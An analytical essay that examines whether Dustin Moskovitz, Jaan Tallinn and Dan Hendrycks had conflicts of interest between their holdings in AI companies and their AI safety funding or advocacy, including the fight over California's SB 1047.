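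Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, stressed that Horizon was separate and said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows, even while it was paying them. He also denied that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees "are motivated by pecuniary interests". Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies, test applicants' beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

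These replies are somewhat persuasive on the question of influence. Moskovitz gave money to a foundation, which funded a nonprofit chosen by a grantmaker. The nonprofit paid a fellow, who worked under a senator's senior staff. A donor who wanted to change a bill's wording to benefit his own shares would have had little control over the result. However, Open Philanthropy had preferences about who took part. In August 2022 it wrote that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

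Stretton had objected that the backers might gain, whatever their motives, so Levine's denial about motives does not answer him. In October 2023 Moskovitz owned shares whose value a new law could change, and his money was supporting people whom lawmakers trusted for advice. That is a conflict of interest under the definition used here. But Stretton exaggerated when he described the fellowship as the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress. Moskovitz was a minor shareholder in one company, and there is no evidence that Anthropic chose, paid or instructed any of the fellows.

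The complaint about disclosure is stronger. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that lawmakers might not know about the conflicts behind the advice they received. He compared the network with one that Schmidt had built in Washington. (Schmidt, as it happens, had invested in the same Anthropic round as Moskovitz.)

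Anthropic publicly announced Moskovitz's investment in 2021. But a senator who wanted to know whether a fellow's funder owned part of an AI company would have had to trace the fellow's funding from Horizon to Open Philanthropy to Moskovitz, and then look up his investments. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought fellows' backing should be fully disclosed. Horizon could have disclosed it by adding a sentence to each fellow's paperwork.

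### The charge moves to the White House

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made this argument in a series of letters to federal agencies in 2024, and named Moskovitz. He wrote that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and accused large AI companies of using the fellows to advance an anti-competitive agenda from inside the Biden administration.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) applied the charge to two officials. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help write AI policy, and Buchanan became one of the main architects of the controls on advanced chip exports to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep those controls.

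The financial link is weaker for Buchanan than for the fellows. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so taxpayers bore the cost rather than Open Philanthropy. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner also acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

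Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET in 2019, before Anthropic existed, so Moskovitz cannot have meant it to raise the value of Anthropic shares. His later grants could have served that purpose, but they continued work he was already funding.

### Was he trying to make money?

Moskovitz's wealth is the best reason to doubt that he stood to profit. Bordelon put his fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023, and a profile from that year, republished by Newsio, put it at more than $12 billion. In March 2023, 0.8 percent of Anthropic was worth $33 million, so even a 2 percent stake would have been worth $82 million, less than 1 percent of the lower estimate. An ordinary day's movement in Facebook's share price could have changed his wealth by more than that.

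The size of the grants does less than it seems to rule out a profit motive. Open Philanthropy gave CSET alone $97 million, more than the whole stake was worth on either assumption, but most of the money came from a charitable foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz and Tuna had already given that money away and could not take it back. A grant from Good Ventures therefore cost Moskovitz nothing personally, while a rise in Anthropic's value would have been his own gain.

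Moskovitz had promised not to keep such a gain. In 2010 he signed the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to donate most of their fortunes. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Nobody could have enforced either promise, but Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that he and Tuna had donated more than $4 billion by November 2025, over $600 million of it that year.

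So he probably did not fund AI policy work to get richer. But his investment could have affected his judgement in another way. Moskovitz backed Anthropic because he thought a company that cared about safety would do some good. He had put his money and reputation behind that belief, so he might have been slower than an outsider to fund people who thought Anthropic was making things worse. Giving away his shares would not entirely remove that risk, because the shares were not its only source.

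### Where did the shares go?

The transfer in early 2025 came more than a year after Bordelon's article. Levine, speaking for the couple, told the New York Times that they transferred the stock so they would not personally profit from selling it on the public market. The Washington Examiner described the purpose as avoiding the appearance of a conflict, but the conflict was real until the transfer.

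Moskovitz gave up a lot of money by giving away his Anthropic shares. If he bought shares only in the Series A, he paid less than the $124 million it raised, since others also invested. If Forbes' figures are right, the shares were worth nearly $500 million when he gave them away. At the offer price in November 2026, they would have been worth up to $12 billion. Fortune had estimated his net worth at $10 billion a year earlier. He could not have known how far the price would rise, but if he had been trying to profit from Anthropic, he would have had good reason to keep the shares.

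It is much less clear who received the shares. Protos quoted Moskovitz as saying, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Most people would take "our foundation" to mean Good Ventures. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient Giving. The two statements are compatible, because Coefficient Giving is legally separate from Good Ventures and only advises it.

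Levine's refusal in November 2026 to name the nonprofit is harder to explain. If Good Ventures holds the shares, there seems to be little reason to withhold its name, since its connection to the couple is well known. The shares may instead be in another nonprofit that Moskovitz loosely calls a foundation. Or Levine may have been cautious about discussing a newly listed stock.

Good Ventures' latest available tax filing does not show whether the foundation held a stake in Anthropic. Protos found that the foundation reported $10.1 billion in assets and named hundreds of public stocks, but grouped its private investments into broad categories. Anthropic was still a private company, so its absence from the named holdings is little evidence that the foundation had no stake. The filing may also cover a year before the gift.

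Without the nonprofit's name, outsiders cannot tell who controls it, who votes its shares, or whether it sold any before the listing. They also cannot tell whether it funds AI policy work or something unrelated, such as malaria prevention. A gift of shares to a US charity can also bring the donor a tax deduction, whose size depends partly on the kind of charity. If the couple claimed one, they benefited personally from the gift, though far less than they would have by keeping the shares.

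No evidence contradicts Moskovitz's statement that he no longer benefits. Lying would be odd, since a false claim about a charity's assets would get him into far worse trouble than owning the shares did. But so far the only public support for the statement is his word and his spokesman's.

### What his philanthropy still stands to gain

If Moskovitz's account is right, he has had no private interest in Anthropic since early 2025, but his philanthropy still has one unless the nonprofit has sold its whole stake. At the offer price, that stake would have been worth up to $12 billion, more than the total assets reported in Good Ventures' latest filing. If the nonprofit is separate from Good Ventures, the listing could have more than doubled the money available for the couple's causes.

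That money rises and falls with Anthropic's share price, which closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and at $82.79 on 25 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. A holding at Forbes' upper limit would have lost about $2 billion between those dates, roughly half of what the couple had donated in their lives up to late 2025.

Berger's distinction between the nonprofit and Coefficient Giving is accurate but offers limited reassurance. Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and Moskovitz and Tuna work closely with Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The couple probably have a say in how the proceeds are spent, wherever the shares are held. If one of their charities gains several billion dollars, the others can spend more freely.

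One Anthropic employee who pledged half of their equity to charity has acknowledged that money promised to good causes still creates bias. A donor may find it easier to excuse a high share price when the proceeds will fund vaccines or safety research rather than personal luxuries. Moskovitz has long seen making money as part of giving it away. In the profile that Newsio republished, he said he held a majority of Asana because it was the best way to invest in support of his philanthropy.

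This conflict is weaker than the earlier one because he cannot spend the gain on himself. It is still a conflict because the funder's job is to reduce the dangers of AI, and part of its future budget may depend on the success of a company that could be one of those dangers. The conflict extends to those who rely on the funder's money, including the nonprofit METR, which tests Anthropic's models, and some journalists who cover the company.

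Bass and others go further and describe a loop in which the Anthropic shares already pay for the warnings about AI, but this is mostly wrong for the grants made so far. Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, overwhelmingly from the couple's Facebook fortune, according to the technology news site TNW. Most of that money would have been available even if Anthropic had failed. The description may become more accurate once the nonprofit can sell its shares on the stock market and spend the proceeds.

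Moskovitz's behaviour at the listing is the best available evidence of whether the remaining interest affects him. That day he called for Anthropic and its rivals to slow down, which few people with a large holding, personal or charitable, would have chosen to do then. He told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He had already written several social media posts worrying about the pace of AI.

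His statement may have cost the nonprofit little. No investor expected Anthropic to slow down because an early backer asked it to. He also asked every leading company to slow down together, which would hurt Anthropic less than stopping alone and might even save it money on the race for computing power. One advantage of giving up his own shares is that he can criticise the company without risking his own fortune.

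His grants will be a better test than his statements of whether he wants the whole industry to slow down. A funder who does should be willing to pay for campaigns that would lower Anthropic's value, and for researchers who think the company should not be building its most powerful models. If the nonprofit also funds that work, its endowment will shrink whenever the work succeeds.

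## Does Jaan Tallinn's stake in Anthropic conflict with his AI safety funding?

Jaan Tallinn led the Anthropic funding round in which Moskovitz invested, but he appears to have kept his shares. According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, Forbes estimates that he invested about $60 million and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the offer price of $83, about 260 times what he put in. He is also one of the largest donors to AI safety, and he co-founded an institute that has called for a halt to work on the most powerful AI systems.

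Tallinn is open about both holding a stake in Anthropic and funding AI safety. In an online forum discussion with critics, he described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". The critics doubt that someone who owns part of an AI company will oppose it as readily as an outsider would.

### What he invested in

Tallinn made his first fortune from Skype, which eBay bought for $2.6 billion in 2005. He was sceptical about the dangers of AI until March 2009, when he spent four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He then began buying shares in AI companies that worried him.

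Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that his stake reached 1 percent. A stake that size would have been worth about $6.5 million when Google bought the company for $650 million in 2014. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) called him an early backer of OpenAI, but Semafor reports that he offered to pay for safety research there and put no money in.

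Tallinn met Dario Amodei through MIRI. Through his company Metaplanet, he led Anthropic's Series A in 2021 and invested again in 2022, in a $580 million round led by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. He did not take a seat on Anthropic's board, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official and former head of MIRI, whom he trusted to represent his concerns. Muehlhauser was on the board partly because of Tallinn's support, and later resigned over a conflict of interest.

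### What he funds

Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, in 2014. He has also funded MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. All four are older than Anthropic, so he cannot have started funding them to raise its value.

Much of his giving now goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One of the forum critics put the fund's grants at $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, gives $34.33 million for the 2025 round, 86 percent of it for AI safety. These sums only roughly indicate his own giving, because other donors contribute to the fund and he says about half of his philanthropy does not appear on its list. Press estimates of his total donations, about $140 million to $150 million, may therefore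 be too low.

The fund's method limits Tallinn's control over individual grants. Six to twelve recommenders estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and an algorithm combines their estimates. He could still favour some groups through the half of his giving that is not on the list.

Tallinn has donated to at least one company he partly owned. Kahn reported that he gave Faculty, a London AI firm, cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 in 2018 and 2020 for work on making AI safer. Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, owned just under 9 percent of Faculty. Even if the gift had raised Faculty's value by its full amount, his share of the increase would have been less than $68,000, far less than he gave.

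### How much is the stake worth?

Tallinn's exact holding is not public, according to NDTV Profit, and he declined to comment on it before the listing. Forbes estimates that he owned 1.15 percent of Anthropic after its funding round in May 2026. An estimate like this depends on how much he invested and at what price, how far later share issues diluted his stake, and whether he sold any shares.

Several of those inputs are uncertain. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic. Teraz może zostać jednym z największych wygranych* credited Tallinn with the whole $124 million Series A, although he was one of several investors. NDTV Profit put Anthropic's valuation in that round at about $461 million, while Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) put it at $623 million. At the lower valuation, each dollar would have bought about a third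 more of the company. Tallinn told the Estonian press that several later rounds had considerably diluted Metaplanet's share, but did not say how much remained.

The published values also refer to different moments:

| Moment | Price | Value of Tallinn's stake |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 funding round | Company valued at $965 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Offer price | $83.00 a share | $15.6 billion |
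| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 a share | $21 billion |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 a share | About $18.3 billion |
| Close, 25 November | $82.79 a share | About $15.6 billion |

CzechCrunch and Ámbito reported the first three values, which imply that Tallinn held about 188 million shares at the listing. The values in the last two rows are that number multiplied by later share prices. Lichtenberg found that Anthropic's founders had about 240 million shares each, so if the estimate is right, Tallinn has more than three-quarters as many as each founder.

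Another difficulty is that news organisations disagree about the value of the whole company. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, put it at $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day, while IBTimes UK's *From OpenAI Rebels to $171 Billion Fortunes* gave CNN's figure of $1.76 trillion. Both used the same share price, so they must have counted different numbers of shares, about 13 billion and 18 billion. The higher count probably includes employees' stock options and awards not yet converted into shares. A 1.15 percent stake would be worth $14.6 billion at the lower valuation and $20.2 billion at the higher one.

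All of these are paper values. Ámbito reports that some shareholders who own more than 0.5 percent of Anthropic face restrictions on selling their shares for up to a year, and Tallinn would own more than that if Forbes is right.

The stake now makes up most of his wealth, whatever its exact value. Ámbito put his net worth at $22.4 billion when trading opened, about 94 percent of it in Anthropic. A 2019 estimate put his fortune at $900 million, so $60 million would have been about 7 percent of it. A 1 percent rise in Anthropic's shares from the offer price would make him $156 million richer, more than press estimates of his lifetime giving.

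### Who gets the money?

Unlike Moskovitz, Tallinn can still profit personally from his stake. His own investment company owns the shares, and he has made no known binding pledge to give them away. CzechCrunch reported after the listing that he had not said what he would do with his new billions.

Tallinn's record gives some reason to expect that he will donate much of the money from his Anthropic stake. Äripäev valued his fortune at €474 million in 2024, the year in which the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away $41 million. Even if other donors supplied part of that, he was probably giving away a substantial fraction of his wealth each year. But his policy of spending the proceeds on safety is a statement of intent, and it does not specify how much he would give or when.

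Tallinn therefore has an actual conflict of interest. He gives away his own money, but he helped create the Future of Life Institute, which presents itself to governments as an advocate for humanity's interests. Many of the groups he funds advise lawmakers or assess AI companies. The size of his stake makes this a serious conflict under the National Academies committee's criteria. He has disclosed that he is an investor, but not how many shares he holds.

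### Does displacing other investors work?

Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He reasoned that a promising AI company would find investors anyway, so if he took a venture capital firm's place, the company would get the same amount of money but have an owner who cared about safety and would spend his profits on it. Ámbito reports that before investing in Anthropic, he asked Dario Amodei to seek rival offers from venture capital firms, so that his money would replace theirs rather than speed up AI development.

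This works fully only if other investors would have supplied the same amount at about the same time. If venture firms would have put in only $50 million of the $124 million, for example, Tallinn and his co-investors added $74 million to Anthropic's budget. The displaced investors must also use their money harmlessly. If they put it into a competing AI company, the industry ends up with more money than it would have had without him.

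Tallinn's critics and defenders disagree about how easily Anthropic could have raised the money elsewhere. *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026) reports that venture capitalists "weren't sold on Anthropic" in 2021, when it had no public product or revenue. In it, Daniela Amodei recalls that investors did not find AI especially exciting at the time. Newcomer also reported that venture firms passed on the company for years. Tallinn wrote on the forum that the founders could have raised as much without him and Moskovitz, perhaps at a better valuation. He may be right even if most firms were not interested, because a few willing ones would have been enough.

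However, part of his explanation weakens his argument. He thought the founders wanted to limit how much venture capitalists' desire for profit influenced their early strategy. If so, had he refused, they might have turned to another sympathetic donor, which would mean he displaced someone who did care about safety. Or they might have started with less money, which would mean he helped Anthropic grow faster.

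Asking for rival offers is still good evidence of what he intended. An investor who cared only about profit would not usually ask a founder to find competing bidders, who could push up the price. NDTV Profit, citing CNBC's sources, also reports that he did not expect the investment to be profitable.

Tallinn's credibility was harder for Anthropic to replace than his money. When the Series A was announced, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission" (MergerLinks, *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic*, 2021). A venture firm could have invested the same amount, but it could not have reassured a safety researcher who was unsure whether to join. Tallinn accepts that pointing to like-minded investors may have helped Anthropic recruit at first. One critic thought that Anthropic could have lost much of its support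 if the whole AI safety community had opposed it, but acknowledged that the community would then have lost its influence over the company.

The displacement argument also supports buying Anthropic shares but not keeping them, because Anthropic received Tallinn's money in 2021 and 2022 and would not have to return any if he sold to someone else. He has a separate reason for owning AI shares. His giving rises with his wealth, and AI shares would probably be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work needs more money. This is a sensible way to plan a charitable budget, but if he funds a campaign that succeeds in slowing AI down, that budget could shrink.

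Even if displacement worked perfectly, so that his investment did no harm, Tallinn would still have a conflict of interest because he would own the same valuable shares.

### His own doubts and his critics'

Tallinn had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. He told Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race. He had hoped to steer AI companies towards safety by investing in them, but by then he believed that "Plan A failed" and that companies whose leaders were privately worried were avoiding public steps to address the problem. He also said that the new models were too risky and that governments should cap the computing power used to train them.

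Tallinn said on the forum that he had hesitated to invest in Anthropic because he worried about signalling approval, which was the main reason someone else had declined to buy shares. He had discussed it with Yudkowsky around that time. Looking back, he did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had refused. When a critic asked whether the safety work he paid for had made up for the extra competition his investments encouraged, he agreed that this was uncertain and said the fund's evaluators often debated such questions.

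The critic also argued that investing in a company makes it socially harder to criticise that company later. He or she suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a startup before investing, so that people thinking of working there would know what to watch for. Tallinn agreed with the point about signalling approval but did not commit to publishing his concerns.

Tallinn's Semafor interview is some evidence that the investment has not silenced him. Two years after the Series A, he said he was not sure Anthropic or anyone else should be building such systems. One outspoken investor does not disprove the general point that ties to a company can discourage criticism of it. Tallinn was already rich and well known, and a researcher who depends on Anthropic's goodwill has more to lose.

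The critic objected more specifically to Tallinn's published list of policies he wants to support, which included legal liability for AI companies, labels on AI products, certification of data centres, speed limits on development and a global off switch. He thought most were too complicated to put much pressure on companies, and that some might even help companies by giving them procedures to follow and later undermine. He wanted Tallinn to pay for local campaigns against new data centres instead. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed updating, and he passed the criticism on to the people revising it.

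The complaint is reasonable as a criticism of tactics, but it is weak evidence of self-interest. Someone trying to protect Anthropic's profits would be unlikely to choose a global off switch. A shareholder might unconsciously prefer ambitious proposals with little chance of passing to smaller campaigns that might hurt his company soon, but nothing in the exchange shows that Tallinn did so.

### The calls to stop

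In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Longterm Wiki lists Tallinn as a signatory of the letter. He said he was disappointed that Anthropic and other AI companies he had funded did not sign. Anthropic's Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions.

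The six-month pause would probably have hurt Anthropic less than it first appears, because OpenAI was ahead and Anthropic might have used the time to catch up. A longer halt would have threatened Anthropic much more, since it was a young company that needed to keep raising money. The letter is therefore fairly good but not conclusive evidence that Tallinn was not trying to protect his stake.

The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was a bigger threat to his wealth. It called for a ban on developing such systems until there was broad scientific agreement that this could be done safely and strong public support for it. Longterm Wiki reports that Tallinn signed it too. Investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion a month earlier, so his stake was worth at least $2.1 billion if he has not bought any shares since. Anthropic could have kept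 selling its existing models under a ban, but much of its value depended on investors' hopes for far more powerful ones.

Bass's loop, in which warnings lead to rules that enrich Anthropic's owners, does not fit a campaign to ban the company's most ambitious work. A shareholder who mainly wanted a higher share price could have supported milder rules or said nothing. Rzeczpospolita noted that the 2023 letter had little effect on the industry, and Tallinn could reasonably have expected to risk little by signing the later one. But he had also helped to found the institute that organised these campaigns.

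An industry-wide halt would apply to both Anthropic and its competitors, so Tallinn's support for one does not show whether he can compare the companies fairly. In the Semafor interview, he called Anthropic "way more safety conscious" than any other AI lab he had seen. He may well have been right, and he had seen several from the inside. But a good reputation for safety helps Anthropic attract staff and customers, which makes his praise less reliable than his criticism.

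## Did Dan Hendrycks stand to profit from California's SB 1047?

Dan Hendrycks's financial interest was far smaller than Tallinn's but much more closely connected to a particular law. In July 2024 he owned part of the testing startup Gray Swan while his nonprofit's lobbying arm was co-sponsoring SB 1047, which would have required tests and outside audits of the largest models. Nine days after Gray Swan launched publicly, it announced that Hendrycks would give up his stake.

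### The bill and the startup

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. In May 2023 the organisation published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed, according to Time. Open Philanthropy gave it about $10 million in grants.

State Senator Scott Wiener announced in mid-2023 that he wanted to write a bill on AI risk, and he contacted the Center for AI Safety. The Center then set up a separate lobbying organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, partly because US law limits how much lobbying a charity can do. Wiener asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps a legislator develop a bill and campaigns for it. The bill, SB 1047, had two other sponsors, Economic Security California Action and the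 youth organisation Encode Justice.

Brandon Gorrell made the case against Hendrycks in the online publication Pirate Wires, writing that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name". The Action Fund's senior policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, had said on a podcast that it gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Both accounts may be partly right, since a senator can control a bill and still depend on specialists for its wording. Economic Security, another sponsor, came up with the bill's public computing cluster, according to Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who supported the bill. The Action Fund probably had more influence over the parts about testing models, which it knew most about.

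The main events of 2024 were:

- 7 February: Wiener introduces SB 1047. Hendrycks soon posts a detailed defence of it online.
- 18 June: An Assembly committee takes up amendments that make outside audits compulsory.
- 2 July: Hendrycks testifies for the bill before the Judiciary Committee.
- 16 July: Gray Swan launches publicly, having worked in secret until then.
- 17 July: Hendrycks replies to people who say he has a conflict of interest.
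- 19 July: Pirate Wires publishes Gorrell's article.
- 25 July: Gray Swan announces that Hendrycks will give up his stake and stay on as an unpaid adviser.
- 28 and 29 August: The Assembly and then the Senate pass the final text.
- 29 September: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it.

*The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* is dated 19 June in the copy credited to Gorrell (2024) and 19 July in the copy from Pirate Wires (2024). The July date must be right, because the article mentions Hendrycks's testimony of 2 July. Hendrycks therefore gave up his shares within six days of the article's publication, rather than five weeks after it, as the June date would imply.

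### What Gray Swan sold

Gray Swan grew out of AI safety research at Carnegie Mellon University. It launched with two products, Shade and Cygnet. Shade automatically attacks AI models to find ways of making them misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming. The company was selling protection as well as tests, since it had won a UK government contract worth about £129,000 for "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement".

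Pirate Wires called Gray Swan "an AI safety compliance company". It is unclear whether Gray Swan had advertised its products as a way to comply with regulation before the article appeared. Gray Swan (2024) rejected the label in its later statement of 25 July. It said that it took no position on SB 1047, that it would not design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, and that it was not and would not become "an AI compliance auditing company". It described its customers as AI developers of every size, who wanted more reliable and secure products.

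*Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link 2026), which announced a funding round in May 2026, mentions tightening regulation around the world as one reason using unsecured AI was becoming more expensive. This is ordinary marketing for a security company, and it does not show that Gray Swan was counting on SB 1047 two years earlier. But it does support the critics' assumption that stricter rules would help the company sell its products.

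### How the audit duty entered the bill

SB 1047 applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, at a computing cost of over $100 million. The most advanced models of mid-2024 used about a tenth of that computing power, so the bill was written for future models.

Until June 2024 the bill did not force any developer to hire an auditor. It told developers to audit their own safety procedures, using third parties "as appropriate", and asked a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to create an optional accreditation scheme for auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis prepared for the hearing on 18 June, explains the amendments that made audits compulsory. The next version of the bill is dated 20 June, which is almost certainly when the duty entered the text. The clause changed again before the legislature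 passed the bill:

| Version | What developers had to do | Start date | Who could be the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June 2024 | Audit their procedures, using third parties "as appropriate" | None for outside audits | Any suitable third party, with optional accreditation |
| Amendments of 18 June | Get a certificate of compliance before using or releasing a model | 1 January 2028 | Auditors accredited by the state |
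| Final text, August | Hire an auditor every year to check compliance | 1 January 2026 | Any third-party auditor who followed best practice, later also state rules |

The final wording, in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), would have required the auditor to write a report on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any failures, and the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety had real authority. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, and the developer would have had to publish it with sensitive material removed. Auditors who broke the rules deliberately or recklessly would have faced fines of up to $10 million in total for related violations. A state agency would have had to issue binding rules on the independence and quality of audits by 1 January 2027.

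Legislators amended the bill on 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. One or more of these amendments moved the start date forward by two years and removed the accreditation requirement. Pirate Wires originally wrote that the state could designate auditors, then published a correction. Its original wording was close to the June text, so the accreditation requirement may already have been removed when the article appeared.

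The committee presented compulsory audits as its own amendment, and no evidence shows that Hendrycks or the Action Fund asked for them. This weakens the idea that he used the bill to create a market for his company, but he may still have had some influence. Committee staff had asked the sponsors about the purpose of at least one other clause, so the sponsors may have had a chance to comment on this one. Hendrycks did testify for the amended bill, two weeks before his company launched.

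### Would Shade have counted as an audit?

Hendrycks first argued that the bill required a different kind of audit from any that Gray Swan could offer. He compared it to the work of the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, and said the auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it had done, not whether its tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits and that he was not involved in any efforts of that kind.

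The final text of SB 1047 mostly supports Hendrycks. A developer that bought Shade would still have needed an auditor, because running Shade on a model would show how the model responded to attacks, but not whether the developer had followed its safety plan, kept its records or given a senior manager enough power to delay a release.

But his distinction was not quite as clear as he suggested. The bill required developers to take "reasonable care" to evaluate whether a model could cause a catastrophe, so an auditor checking compliance would have had to consider whether the tests were reasonable. Gray Swan's technical knowledge would have been useful for this, and the bill did not explicitly bar a testing company from becoming an auditor. The state's independence rules would have determined whether Gray Swan could audit a developer that used its tools.

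The testing duties were a more likely source of business than the audits. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the text sent to the governor, required a developer to describe its tests before training a model. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and put safeguards in place. The developer also had to keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests.

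If a developer bought Shade for this purpose, the developer's engineers would run thousands of attacks, record which ones succeeded, and repair the model. The auditor would later check that the tests had taken place and that managers had acted on the results. Shade would have helped the developer prepare for the audit without being part of it. In his article, Gorrell accepted that Gray Swan would not be the independent auditor and argued that it could sell the tests developers needed for their safety plans.

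Gray Swan's denial did not really address this version of the charge. The company said its products were not designed for the bill's auditing requirements, which was probably true, but it did not mention the testing requirements. It also said its business model was independent of the bill. That was true in that a company could want Shade without any law requiring tests, but the bill might still have brought in more customers.

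Some earlier wording suited Gray Swan even better. The early June version required developers to explain how their tests took account of modifications by "third-party experts" trying to demonstrate a model's dangerous abilities. That is close to outside red-teaming, and it was in the bill before the committee made audits compulsory. The final text no longer mentioned these experts. However, the committee also removed an exemption for developers who could show that a model had no hazardous capabilities, so every developer of a covered model would have to assess its risks.

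### How much could he have gained?

There is no public estimate of Hendrycks's share of Gray Swan or of the company's value in July 2024, so nobody can calculate what the bill might have been worth to him. The bill would have applied to few companies, because few could spend $100 million on computing power for one model. Those companies could have tested their models themselves, used free tools or hired one of Gray Swan's competitors.

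If, for example, the bill had led ten developers to each spend an extra $500,000 a year on outside tests, it would have created $5 million a year in new business. Winning a fifth of that would have raised Gray Swan's revenue by $1 million a year, roughly six times the value of its UK contract. That sum would be negligible for OpenAI or Google, but it could have made a real difference to a newly launched startup.

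Pirate Wires went further and suggested that Hendrycks might gain "enormous power" over the AI industry because tests from his company, Gray Swan, could become the standard for judging whether a model was safe. This was exaggerated, since nothing in the bill gave Gray Swan a special role. The state would have issued the official guidance, which had to be consistent with guidance from federal standards bodies.

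The worry about standards had some basis, though. If a developer's model caused harm, the bill required courts to consider how the developer's safety plan compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. If most large developers used Shade, one that did not might find it harder to prove it had taken reasonable care. An early supplier with well-known customers could benefit from that even if no official recommended its product.

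Hendrycks probably stood to gain something if the bill became law, but the gain was likely indirect and modest. It would have been much larger if Gray Swan had planned to become an auditor.

### What the public knew

The critics' strongest point is the timing of the disclosure. Hendrycks had already defended the bill in public and testified for it, and the Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 votes to 1, before the public learned that he had co-founded a company selling AI safety tests. Startups often keep their products secret before launch, but he could have told legislators that he had a financial interest in AI testing without revealing technical details. It is unclear whether he privately told Wiener or anyone on the committees.

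His first replies did not help much. He called himself an adviser to Gray Swan, while its website listed him as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". Gorrell also pointed out that saying Gray Swan had no intention or plan to offer audits was weaker than saying it never would. Gray Swan resolved that objection the following week with a statement ruling out compliance audits.

However, Gray Swan's own launch made the connection public, critics were writing about it within a day, and the Assembly did not vote on the final text for another six weeks. The late disclosure is a fair criticism of how Hendrycks behaved during the spring and early summer, but any legislator who thought the connection mattered had time to ask about it before the final vote.

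### The $20 million claim

After the veto, Alexander wrote that Hendrycks had a reputation for being incorruptible. As evidence, he said Hendrycks "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" after "trolls" used it to accuse him of a conflict of interest. Supporters could easily take this to mean that Hendrycks's Gray Swan shares were worth $20 million and that he sacrificed them for the bill.

Alexander corrected this in a footnote after readers questioned it. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less than $20 million. That figure, which comes from Hendrycks, referred to shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which he had been advising on safety since 2023. Hendrycks says he turned the shares down, which is different from giving away shares he already owned.

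The xAI offer also had little to do with the dispute over Gray Swan. In a profile published after xAI's launch in July 2023, Time reported that Hendrycks held no equity in the company and took a salary of $1 a year, which he said was to avoid conflicts of interest. If he had turned down the $20 million by then, he did so long before anyone criticised him over SB 1047.

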